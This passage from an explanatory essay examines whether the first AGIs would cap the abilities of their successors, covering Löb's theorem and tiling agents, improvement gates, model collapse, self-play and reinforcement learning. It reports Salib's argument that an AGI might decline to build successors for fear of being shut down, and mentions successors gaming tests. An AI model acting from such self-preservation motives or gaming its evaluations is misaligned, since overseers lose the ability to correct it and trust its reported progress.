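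Hardware could also delay superintelligence after the software is ready. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, the supply grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, and the software takes 11.8 years to advance from AGI to superintelligence. If the world has eight times the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrives, it will have enough for superintelligence after about 10 years, so hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice as much, reaching the required supply takes almost 16 years, so hardware adds about four years.

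Finally, progress can feed on itself across a group of laboratories even if it couldn't in any one of them. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and ideas from each add 0.4 to the other. The number for the pair is then 1.1. In Burtsev's scenarios, an open network gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for labs that share little, even though the open network puts less effort into research. A weak founder could therefore have rapidly improving descendants if they learned from other lineages, although their success would be little evidence of what the founder could have achieved in isolation.

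### How high the ceilings might be

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end an intelligence explosion:

- Intelligence itself may have a limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict chaotic events.
- There may be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support. The solar system has only one star, and spreading beyond it would be slow.
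- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially skills and circumstances that people can't easily put into words.
- Limitations inherent in the starting AI may stop progress before any of the other ceilings does.

Only the last of these is about founders directly, and Ord doesn't say what such limitations might be. The two most general ceilings would be the same for every lineage with access to the same resources. The ceilings for chips, algorithms and data are less clear-cut, because they lie in the world but a lineage can escape them by switching to a different technology or collecting more data. If a founder left its descendants unable to do this, such a ceiling would become permanent for them.

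Ord gives an example of how the first AGIs could limit their successors. Much recent progress has come from training AIs on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even with unlimited computing power, this training might not make AIs good at work that has no clear test of quality. If the first AGIs were excellent at checkable problems and poor at everything else, they might struggle to invent a different way of training their successors.

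Physical limits certainly exist but are probably very distant. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) cites research on how the speed of light, quantum noise and gravity restrict computation, and notes that the supply of matter sets a final limit. He adds that a perfect checkers player cannot get better at the game, and that some mathematical problems have no general method of solution, however intelligent the solver.

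The Legg-Hutter score, which measures average task performance, also has a theoretical maximum that doesn't depend on the first AGIs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an idealized agent, AIXI, that achieves this maximum. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it. The maximum doesn't determine how close a system can get with the resources available, and two lineages of AGIs might still get stuck at different distances from it.

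*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, compares possible AI abilities with human expertise. It concludes that prediction has real limits, but that in practice they do little to cap AI, which could still improve substantially on human intelligence. If this is right, a lineage of AGIs that stopped near the human level was probably limited by its own technology or ancestry.

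### Do all lineages end up in the same place?

Yampolskiy proposes that the limits on intelligence lie in the world and not in the first AGIs. According to his convergence theory, all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will arrive at the same software architecture, a practical approximation of AIXI, however the first AGI was designed. He bases this on a thought experiment. If intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will eventually reach it by different routes. They will then try to run faster by making their code smaller, until each has found the smallest program with that level of ability.

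He says systems might not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally small programs have the maximum ability, or if the systems specialize in different environments.

More seriously, the argument assumes that every lineage reaches the upper limit, which anyone who thinks founders can hold back their descendants would deny. The last step is also doubtful, because small programs are often slow. A program that stores a table of answers is longer than one that works them out each time, but it usually runs faster. Systems optimized for speed might therefore settle on different designs. But even if their programs differed, founders would set no limit as long as all lineages reached the same level of ability.

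The same paper includes an argument for the opposite conclusion, that no program can make itself able to solve a problem it couldn't solve before. If a program rewrites its code and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve it all along. Yampolskiy says informally that an agent able to produce a more intelligent one would already be as capable as its product. But by this reasoning, anything a founder's descendants ever do counts as something the founder could do. The founder limit is then true by definition, and people can't use it to judge how dangerous the descendants might be compared with the founder they tested.

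Some of the obstacles Yampolskiy describes give better reasons to think the starting point matters. Small errors that do no immediate harm could accumulate over generations until a system misjudges its successors. A system's complexity might also grow faster than its ability to understand itself, until it can no longer redesign itself. Two lineages could run into these problems at different levels of intelligence if one began with a cleaner or simpler design.

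With a small change, the growth equation can show how the outcome could depend on where the founder starts. Ord's conditions for faster-than-exponential growth require progress to be possible at every level above the starting point. Suppose instead that progress falls to zero at A = 1.5, because a system at that level can't find an idea needed to improve it, but is possible again above 1.5, up to a ceiling of 1,000. A lineage whose founder starts at 1 never passes 1.5, while one whose founder starts at 2 approaches 1,000.

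The same equation describes both lineages, and they share the same world, the same available ideas and the same chips. The obstacle lies in the world, as this view holds, but the founder still determines which side of it a lineage is on. If the weaker lineage isn't isolated, humans or other AGIs could supply the missing idea, and it would then reach the same ceiling as the stronger one.

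## Whether a maker must be able to vouch for its successor

Alexander's theorem places a child below its parent only if the parent knows that the child is truthful. A parent without this knowledge could still build a child that happens to be truthful, or one that it has merely tested and found reliable, and the theorem wouldn't apply. So the theorem limits a lineage only if its members insist on knowing that their successors are truthful, or happen to know it anyway.

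A maker might insist on proof that its successor is safe because small risks add up over many generations. If each new system has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a lineage has about a 90% chance of getting through ten generations safely, but only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. A proof would remove the risks it covers. In 2013, researchers at MIRI asked whether an AI that demanded proof could ever approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as itself. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such approval surprisingly hard.

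### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the statement "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X.

This rules out general trust in one's own proofs. A system that could prove that all its proofs are correct could prove the quoted sentence for every X, including "1 equals 0". By the theorem, it could then prove that 1 equals 0. The argument for the theorem goes like this:

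1. Suppose the system can prove that if X is provable, X is true.
2. Write a sentence L that amounts to "if this system can prove L, then X is true". Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves.
3. The system can work out what a proof of L would lead to. It could check that proof, so it could also prove that L is provable. Together with L itself, this would give it a proof of X.
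4. The system can therefore prove that if L is provable, X is provable. By step 1, it can also prove that X would then be true.
5. It has now proved "if L is provable, then X is true", which is L. So L is provable, and X follows.

The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once agents can form self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the contradiction and still reasonably model human knowledge and belief.

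### An AI that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AGI acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it can't predict what a more capable system will do. It has to argue in general that those actions will be safe, because the successor will act only when it has proved that an action is safe, and whatever the successor proves is true.

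*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why vouching for a successor is harder than approving a single action. An agent that delegates has to affirm in advance every judgement the other agent might make, rather than accept just one. A machine that rewrites its own code has the same problem, since it can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

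The difficulty in vouching for a successor is proving that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents the AGI from proving this if the successor uses the same formal system. The AGI can prove it only if the successor uses a weaker one.

For example, let level 0 be ordinary arithmetic. Level 1 adds an axiom that everything level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same axiom about level 1, and so on. A founder at level 3 can approve a child at level 2, which can approve a grandchild at level 1, which can approve a great-grandchild at level 0. The great-grandchild can't approve another system at level 0. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. They called an agent that can approve successors like itself a tiling agent, because the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

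The descent resembles the one in Alexander's theorem, but that theorem compares a parent with a child it already vouches for, while the Löbian obstacle restricts what a cautious parent will agree to build. In both cases, the loss may have little practical effect for a long time. For example, an AI that designs chips would rarely notice whether it was reasoning at level 2 or level 3.

### Ways round the obstacle

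Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of formal theories in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. The theories keep getting weaker but never become weaker than ordinary arithmetic. However, Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that they are consistent but unsound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some falsehoods.

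AGIs in an endless line can each prove that their successor will achieve a goal, yet they may never achieve it. Suppose each one has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. Each proves that its successor will make sure of this, builds the successor and leaves the button alone. Nobody ever presses the button, even though every AGI has a proof that somebody will.

Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed an endless sequence of sound theories, but each proves only that the next is consistent, not that it is sound. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can't wrongly prove that a program will never do something, because if the program did do it, arithmetic could prove that too, and the theory would contradict itself. A parent that knows its child is consistent can therefore rely on the child's proofs that an action will never lead to disaster, as long as the child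 has described the world correctly. It can't rely on the child's proofs that something good will eventually happen, such as somebody pressing the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets parent and child use the same formal system. The system contains a symbol, κ (kappa), that stands for an unspecified whole number. Each AGI trusts its child's reasoning for one step fewer than its own. If κ were 1,000 for the founder, it would be 999 for the child and 998 for the grandchild. But the axioms contain only the symbol, not its value, so they are the same in every generation. The drawback is that each AGI can prove only that things will go well for κ steps, not forever.

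Other proposals don't require certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described a program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes for longer. It comes to trust its later self, roughly in the sense that if it learns its later self will give a claim a probability of at least 90%, it gives the claim about 90% or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the program never treats its later self as certain to be right. But the result holds only approximately and in the long run, and nobody can say in advance how long that takes. It also applies to later stages of one program, not to a successor with a new design, and the program is far too slow to use.

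*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also studies agents that reason with probabilities. It defines one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face.

Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that chooses a plan for every possible situation at once. If its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in one calculation, so no decision-maker has to trust another. They then consider a more realistic agent, which makes its choices one at a time. Their proof for this case also assumes that the agent's separate choices never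 work against each other. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

The undated working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extend this work to agents that misjudge their own future choices. Such an error can strengthen an agent's preference for modifying itself by up to the size of the error, so the errors have to shrink to zero as the agent learns.

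An agent can trust its successor in this sense without knowing that the successor is truthful, so Alexander's limit doesn't apply. But its trust could be mistaken.

### How much trust the limit needs

An endless sequence of theories is possible if each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not if each proves something much stronger about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh work out what happens in between. Logicians classify claims by complexity, and they call a theory sound for a class if every claim it proves in that class is true. In the table, every theory in a sequence must itself have the property it proves about the next one.

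| What each theory proves about the next | Example of a claim this makes reliable | Does an endless sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| It is consistent | "This program never halts" | Yes |
| It is Σ₁-sound | "This program halts" | Yes |
| It is Π₃-sound | "For every x there is a y such that this program never halts when given x and y" | Not one that a computer could list |
| It is Π¹₁-sound | "This program is an ordinal notation" | No |

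Σ₁-soundness is equivalent to soundness for a slightly larger class, Π₂, which includes claims such as "this program halts on every input".

The proof that no endless sequence exists in the Π¹₁ case starts by assuming that one does. This assumption is called D. Removing the first theory leaves another endless sequence. Because the first theory is sound, it is consistent with the existence of the remaining sequence. It also proves that the second theory is sound, so it is consistent with everything D requires. This argument uses only D and some basic axioms, and it shows that those assumptions are consistent. But Gödel showed that only contradictory assumptions can prove their own consistency, so D must be false.

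The same argument doesn't work with Σ₁-soundness, because a Σ₁-sound theory can still contradict the true claim that every later theory proves the required statement about its successor.

In Pakhomov and Walsh's endless sequence for Σ₁-soundness, each theory has a false axiom, which states that a certain reliable theory has a proof of a falsehood. The number that encodes this supposed proof is the start of a countdown. The first theory can prove that its successors are Σ₁-sound for that many steps, the next for one step fewer, and so on. No such number exists, so the countdown never reaches zero. The theories are still Σ₁-sound, because the false axiom never leads to a false claim that some program halts. But a truthful AGI in Alexander's sense couldn't believe the axiom. Fallenstein's sequence avoids this problem because all its theories are sound, but it guarantees only consistency, which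 is weaker than Σ₁-soundness.

Even for consistency, there is a limit to what anyone can know in advance. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smorynski and Robert Solovay independently showed that there is no endless sequence of theories for which elementary arithmetic, a weak theory of whole numbers, can prove that each theory proves the next one consistent. A founder that used only elementary arithmetic might be able to approve its successor, but it couldn't prove that the approvals would continue forever.

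The Π₃ result leaves open whether there are endless sequences that no computer could list. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) shows that the answer depends partly on how strong the trust is and how complex the sequence's definition is. An isolated lineage of programs that made no random choices would produce a sequence that a computer could list, so Π₃ trust would be enough to rule out an endless lineage of this kind.

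Alexander's proof needs trust of the Π¹₁ kind, because the parent must know that every program on the child's list is an ordinal notation. A parent that trusts its child only about which programs halt can't conclude this. Most makers would have no reason to want more than the weaker kinds of trust, which cover claims about what programs do, such as "this controller will never open the valve" and "this program will answer every request." These results don't rule out a lineage that continues forever with every parent able to vouch for its child on such claims.

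However, all known endless sequences involve artificial theories that logicians built using self-reference and similar tricks. According to *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021), the theories that mathematicians actually use seem to fall into an order with no endless descents, and nobody has fully explained why. *A Robust Proof-Theoretic Well-Ordering* (Walsh, 2022) offers a partial explanation: the methods logicians use to prove a theory consistent are often strong enough to prove it Π¹₁-sound as well. AGIs that reasoned in similar ways might gain this stronger knowledge without looking for it, and Alexander's limit would then apply to them.

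### Testing in place of proof

Today's commercial AI systems are trained networks, which their developers test but do not prove to be truthful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. It also doubts that proofs about the outside world would be any safer, because an agent can prove things about its surroundings only by making arbitrary assumptions about how likely various observations are and how reliable its memory is. Such proofs are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. Only proofs in pure mathematics avoid these assumptions.

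The objection is fair when applied to an AGI that wants proof that its successor will do good in the world. It is weaker against Alexander's theorem, which concerns mathematical knowledge. But it suggests that real makers will rely on tests, and a maker that relies on tests can build a successor it can't vouch for.

Testing also has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a "gate", a program that decides whether to replace an AI system with a proposed new version. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof describes a new version that runs a copy of the gate on itself, then performs badly if the copy accepts it and well if the copy rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way.

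The problem remains if the gate only has to find one improvement among many proposals. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, and keeping its code secret makes its mistakes harder to exploit but doesn't remove them. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because a person isn't a fixed program that always reaches a decision, but an isolated lineage would have no humans to consult.

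A gate could instead accept only improvements that come with a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Moser and colleagues show that a gate like this never accepts a bad change but misses infinitely many good ones. A lineage that requires proof may therefore miss improvements as well as run into the Löbian obstacle.

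Because real tests have time limits and cover a limited number of candidates, a gate can try every candidate and pick one that scores higher than the current system. The chosen candidate is sure to score higher on the test, but its true ability may be lower. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to finish within the time limit, so it scores 0. Its successor solves one of them quickly, eight slowly and the tenth not at all, so it scores 1 although it can solve only nine tasks. After five such rounds, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from ten to five. This happens without any cheating, and every gate based on the test would have accepted every change. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

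Alexander's theorem no longer limits a lineage that relies on tests instead of proof, but these results show that such a lineage can decline for many generations while every test appears to show progress. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that tested systems usually get worse.

Testing could also make the theorem apply again, because Alexander doesn't require a parent's knowledge to come from proof. Suppose a parent has its child's code, tests the child for years and then accepts as a fact that the child is truthful. If the child is truthful, the parent meets the theorem's conditions and outranks the child. A parent that instead puts the probability at 99.9% doesn't meet the conditions. This difference between the parents doesn't affect what their children can do, which is another reason to doubt that the theorem limits the abilities that matter for safety.

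### AGIs that decline to build successors

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AGI that can't vouch for a successor might refuse to build one. People worry about creating an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make sure it will share their goals. An AGI that considers building a more capable AGI faces the same problem, since a successor with different goals might shut it down or undo its work. The same applies to an AGI that considers improving itself, if the changes might alter its goals. An AGI that understood the danger and couldn't remove it would therefore have a reason not to build a successor or improve itself.

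The first AGIs would then limit how intelligent later ones become, even if they were able to build better ones. Chalmers had already named motives as the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, and Salib describes a motive that many different AGIs could share. But this motive might only delay more intelligent successors. A cautious AGI could work on the alignment problem first and build its successor once it had a solution. In the meantime, it could build systems it could vouch for, and these might still be better than it at most tasks.

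bhauth (2023), in *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, suggests that a lineage could also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. Building a more intelligent system takes different actions at every stage, so the aim of doing so might get lost as the systems change. Self-improvement would then have "a fixed depth set by the initial design", possibly not far above human level. bhauth's evidence is an analogy with people. Human intelligence seems to require a long childhood, which gives people more time to drift away from the goals that evolution favoured, and this cost may have kept humans from becoming more intelligent. The analogy is speculative, and bhauth thinks it equally possible that the aim would survive, because more intelligence is useful for almost any goal. A commenter on the post also doubted that a very different kind of mind would drift to the same extent.

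Competition is a serious problem for Salib's argument. An AGI that holds back may lose out to a rival that doesn't, and fear of this could lead even a cautious AGI to build a successor. It also takes only one AGI to start a lineage. If each of ten AGIs had an independent 80% chance of declining to build a successor, the chance that all ten would decline would be about 11%. The most intelligent systems would then descend from the makers that worried least about vouching for their successors.

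AGIs might also be careless. Humans are the only makers known to have faced this choice, and many are trying to build systems more capable than themselves without knowing how to align them. An AGI could make the same mistake through overconfidence, or because it trusted a test its successor had learned to game. Moser and colleagues describe such gaming as routine in current automated pipelines. An AGI that knew this might be more cautious.

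Finally, the AGI might have no conflict of interest with its successor. It might not mind being replaced, as long as the successor pursued the same goals. It might also be able to pass on its goals more easily than humans can pass on theirs, since it could copy parts of its own network into the successor and compare how the two behave. Or it might care only about finishing its current task, in which case a successor wouldn't threaten anything it valued. Salib's argument is strongest for an AGI with long-term goals of its own and no reliable way to pass them on. Whether the first AGIs will be like that depends on how people train them.

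There is little direct evidence. Current systems will work on successors when people tell them to, as in Conitzer's small trial and at the companies that Chan and colleagues describe. This is weak evidence about AGIs, because Conitzer's new model was far too small to threaten anything, and people at the companies still decide whether to build the next system. A better test would give an AI system with stable long-term goals a real choice about whether to build a more capable system that might not share those goals.

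## Whether a system can surpass the one that trains it

Even if an AGI is willing to build a more capable successor, an isolated lineage can improve only by using what the founder knew and what its descendants can work out from that. One argument from information theory is that such a lineage can improve almost not at all, because computation alone adds very little information. In experiments, some AI systems have far surpassed whatever trained them, while others got steadily worse with each generation.

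### How much information a lineage can add

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a billion zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A billion random coin tosses have a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can produce them.

Suppose a founder is isolated and deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. Anyone with its code could recreate its millionth descendant using a short program:

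1. Run the founder until it has built its child.
2. Run the child until it has built its own child.
3. Carry on until the count reaches a million.

This program consists of the founder's code, the number 1,000,000 and a few fixed instructions. A million takes 20 bits to write in binary. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Shane Legg, 2006) gives a way to write a number *n* that also marks where it ends, using at most log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + 1 bits. This is about 30 bits for a million and 52 for a trillion. A founder with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is 1.6 trillion bits long, so recording the number of generations, even a million, adds fewer bits than two extra weights would.

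Random choices could add more information. If each system picked its child's design at random from ten options, recording the choices would take about 3.3 bits per generation, or 3.3 million bits over a million generations. But random bits contain no knowledge of the world, and something still has to tell the good designs from the bad ones.

Low complexity needn't limit ability, though. A short program can play perfect chess by working through every possible continuation, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move. A descendant that found a fast way to play nearly as well would be far more useful, even if it were no more complex.

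Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the same point by distinguishing the information a system has from the information it can access. Suppose one of 1,024 boxes in a row contains a prize. The row contains 10 bits of information about the prize's location. Someone with time to open only half the boxes gains 5.5 bits on average, while someone who can open them all gains the full 10, so more work extracts more information from the same row.

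The limit matters most for facts that the founder's knowledge doesn't settle. If nobody in a lineage has ever observed a certain planet, none of them can work out how many moons it has just by thinking. But mathematics, programming and much of AI design are more like the row of boxes, because the founder already has most of the relevant information and its descendants have to search for the answers.

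### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg's main theorem gives the information argument some of its force back. It concerns programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it can use as much time and memory as it likes. Legg proved that no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity:

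1. Take any predictor, and write a program that runs it and always prints the opposite of its guess.
2. The predictor gets every digit of this program's output wrong.
3. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip each digit.
4. So every predictor fails on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. A predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n* or more.

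If a million generations add only about 30 bits of complexity, no descendant can learn every sequence that is much more complex than its founder. So the founder limits what its descendants can learn, even if they have unlimited computing power.

But the ceiling depends on the founder's complexity, not its ability. A network with random weights, for example, is extremely complex but can't predict anything. A real founder might have a complexity of a trillion bits and still fail on sequences that a thousand-bit program produces. That leaves its descendants a lot of room to improve, though they may not be able to use all of it. Legg describes a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* that can learn every sequence up to complexity *n*, but it has to contain a number that no program can compute in general.

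The theorem also applies only to predictors that succeed on every sequence below a certain complexity, which no practical task requires. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning. A descendant needs to predict only the kinds of sequence that occur in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish how much complexity that takes. It supports the claim that founders set some ceiling, but that ceiling could be far above anything that matters in practice.

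### Models trained on their own output

The simplest way for one model to train another is to have the second imitate the first's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text from the first, and so on. The models got worse over the generations, a decline researchers call model collapse. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data.

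Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the experiment had thrown away most of the old data each time, whereas in practice people would keep it. They showed in a simple statistical model that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one replaces the data, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value if new data is added to the old. They also trained language models and found no collapse when they kept the original data.

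Zenil and colleagues explain both results with simple mathematics. A child that imitates its parent perfectly is an exact copy, so perfect imitation can't lead to improvement. Imperfect imitation loses variety, and in an idealized model, each generation that learns only from *N* samples of its parent's output loses on average a fraction 1/*N* of the diversity. Half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations with 100 samples, or about 6,900 generations with 10,000 samples.

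Surprisingly little outside data is enough to prevent this. Suppose a lineage mixes real data into its training, but the share falls in each generation, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. Ignoring sampling noise, only 1% of the founder's error remains after 99 generations, even though the share is approaching zero. If the share falls faster, from 1/4 to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. Whether the error disappears depends on the sum of the shares across all generations.

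Some disagreement remains about less favourable mixtures of original and synthetic data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from producing better models. But neither side claims that a model becomes better than its parent by imitating it, since keeping the original data only prevents a decline.

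Zenil and colleagues conclude that improvement requires a system to propose and test explicit models of how something works, such as programs or equations. They doubt that predicting the next word is enough to produce this. As evidence, they measured how well 26 language models predicted strings of digits from a collection of 177,591 small programs. They compared the language models with a method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A predictor that gave this method a tenth of its weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5.

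So these models weren't close to ideal reasoners, at least on this artificial task. But even the largest, with 35 billion parameters, was small by current standards, and Zenil and colleagues accept that the newest commercial systems already combine language models with the kind of testing they recommend. Their argument therefore applies to one method of training and doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is impossible.

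### Learning from the rules of a game

The Go program AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a system that surpassed everything that trained it. It started with the rules and a network that chose moves at random, and improved as follows:

1. The network suggests promising moves, and a search program looks ahead to see where they lead.
2. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, and the program plays it.
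3. When the game ends, the rules decide who won.
4. Training changes the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to match the results of its own search, which plays better than the network alone. After 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

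Information theory permits this because the rules of Go already determine perfect play. Anyone could recreate the final network from the training program, the rules and a record of the random choices, but nobody could have guessed its moves by reading the rules. Zenil and colleagues don't count self-play as closed self-training, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed whatever the network learns. An isolated lineage could keep such rules, so it could improve in this way without outside help.

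However, the rules can correct only the mistakes that come up in play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program that also learned through self-play. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo by luring it into blunders rather than playing Go well. KataGo had trained against versions of itself, which had never used similar tactics.

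Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which can generate their own problems and learn from solving them. Chen and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that self-training works in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and works less well in fields where no program can.

### Strong models with weaker teachers

A system can also surpass one that trains it on some wrong answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples from a set of language tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than its teacher, typically recovering about half of the gap between the teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher scored 60 and GPT-4 could score 80 with correct labels, GPT-4 would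 score about 70 with the teacher's labels.

GPT-4 performed better still when its training favored its own confident answers over the teacher's. But the simple method recovered only about a tenth of the gap in predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moses Charikar and colleagues, 2024) explains part of how a student model can outperform the weaker model that trains it. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as it fails to fit the teacher's labels. The student gains by answering correctly where its prior knowledge makes the teacher's mistakes hard to reproduce, so a student that can reproduce every mistake gains nothing.

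GPT-4 had gained that prior knowledge from a huge amount of human text before the experiment began, and the weak labels mostly indicated which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues warned that the text might have included examples of similar tasks done by people more capable than the weak teacher. The result still counts against the parent limit, since a parent could train a larger network on the same human text and guide it with labels that are often wrong. But it isn't evidence that an isolated lineage could produce knowledge from nothing.

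### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model before this training, called the base model, serves as the parent here.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained model can solve anything that its base model couldn't. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@256 roughly measures the range of problems it can solve at all. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

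The two scores can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. They mostly compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reinforcement-trained versions. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

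The researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school arithmetic problems it could solve, and for 24 of the 25 it had reasoned correctly at least once, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

If this were the complete answer, the founder limit would restrict which problems a lineage could ever solve, although its later members would solve them far more reliably. Work published since then suggests a more complicated answer.

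#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the usual training hides new abilities by destroying old ones. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise pass@256. It can only make the model rely more heavily on the methods it already uses most. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training for 20 rounds instead of 5 raised average pass@1 on two sets of problems from 37.3% to 37.7%, but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

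Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Training only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder tests.

Their own training method mostly ignores problems that the model can already solve. It raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three other sets of problems, it raised pass@256 by at most 0.4 percentage points. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the problems counted as unsolvable may have been merely difficult.

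*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If a model rarely solves a problem, training may commit it to a wrong approach before it produces a correct attempt. The losses should then fall mainly on problems that the base model could only just solve.

#### The edge of competence

In any study of commercial models, nobody knows exactly what data the base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training their own models, with only 100 million parameters, on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

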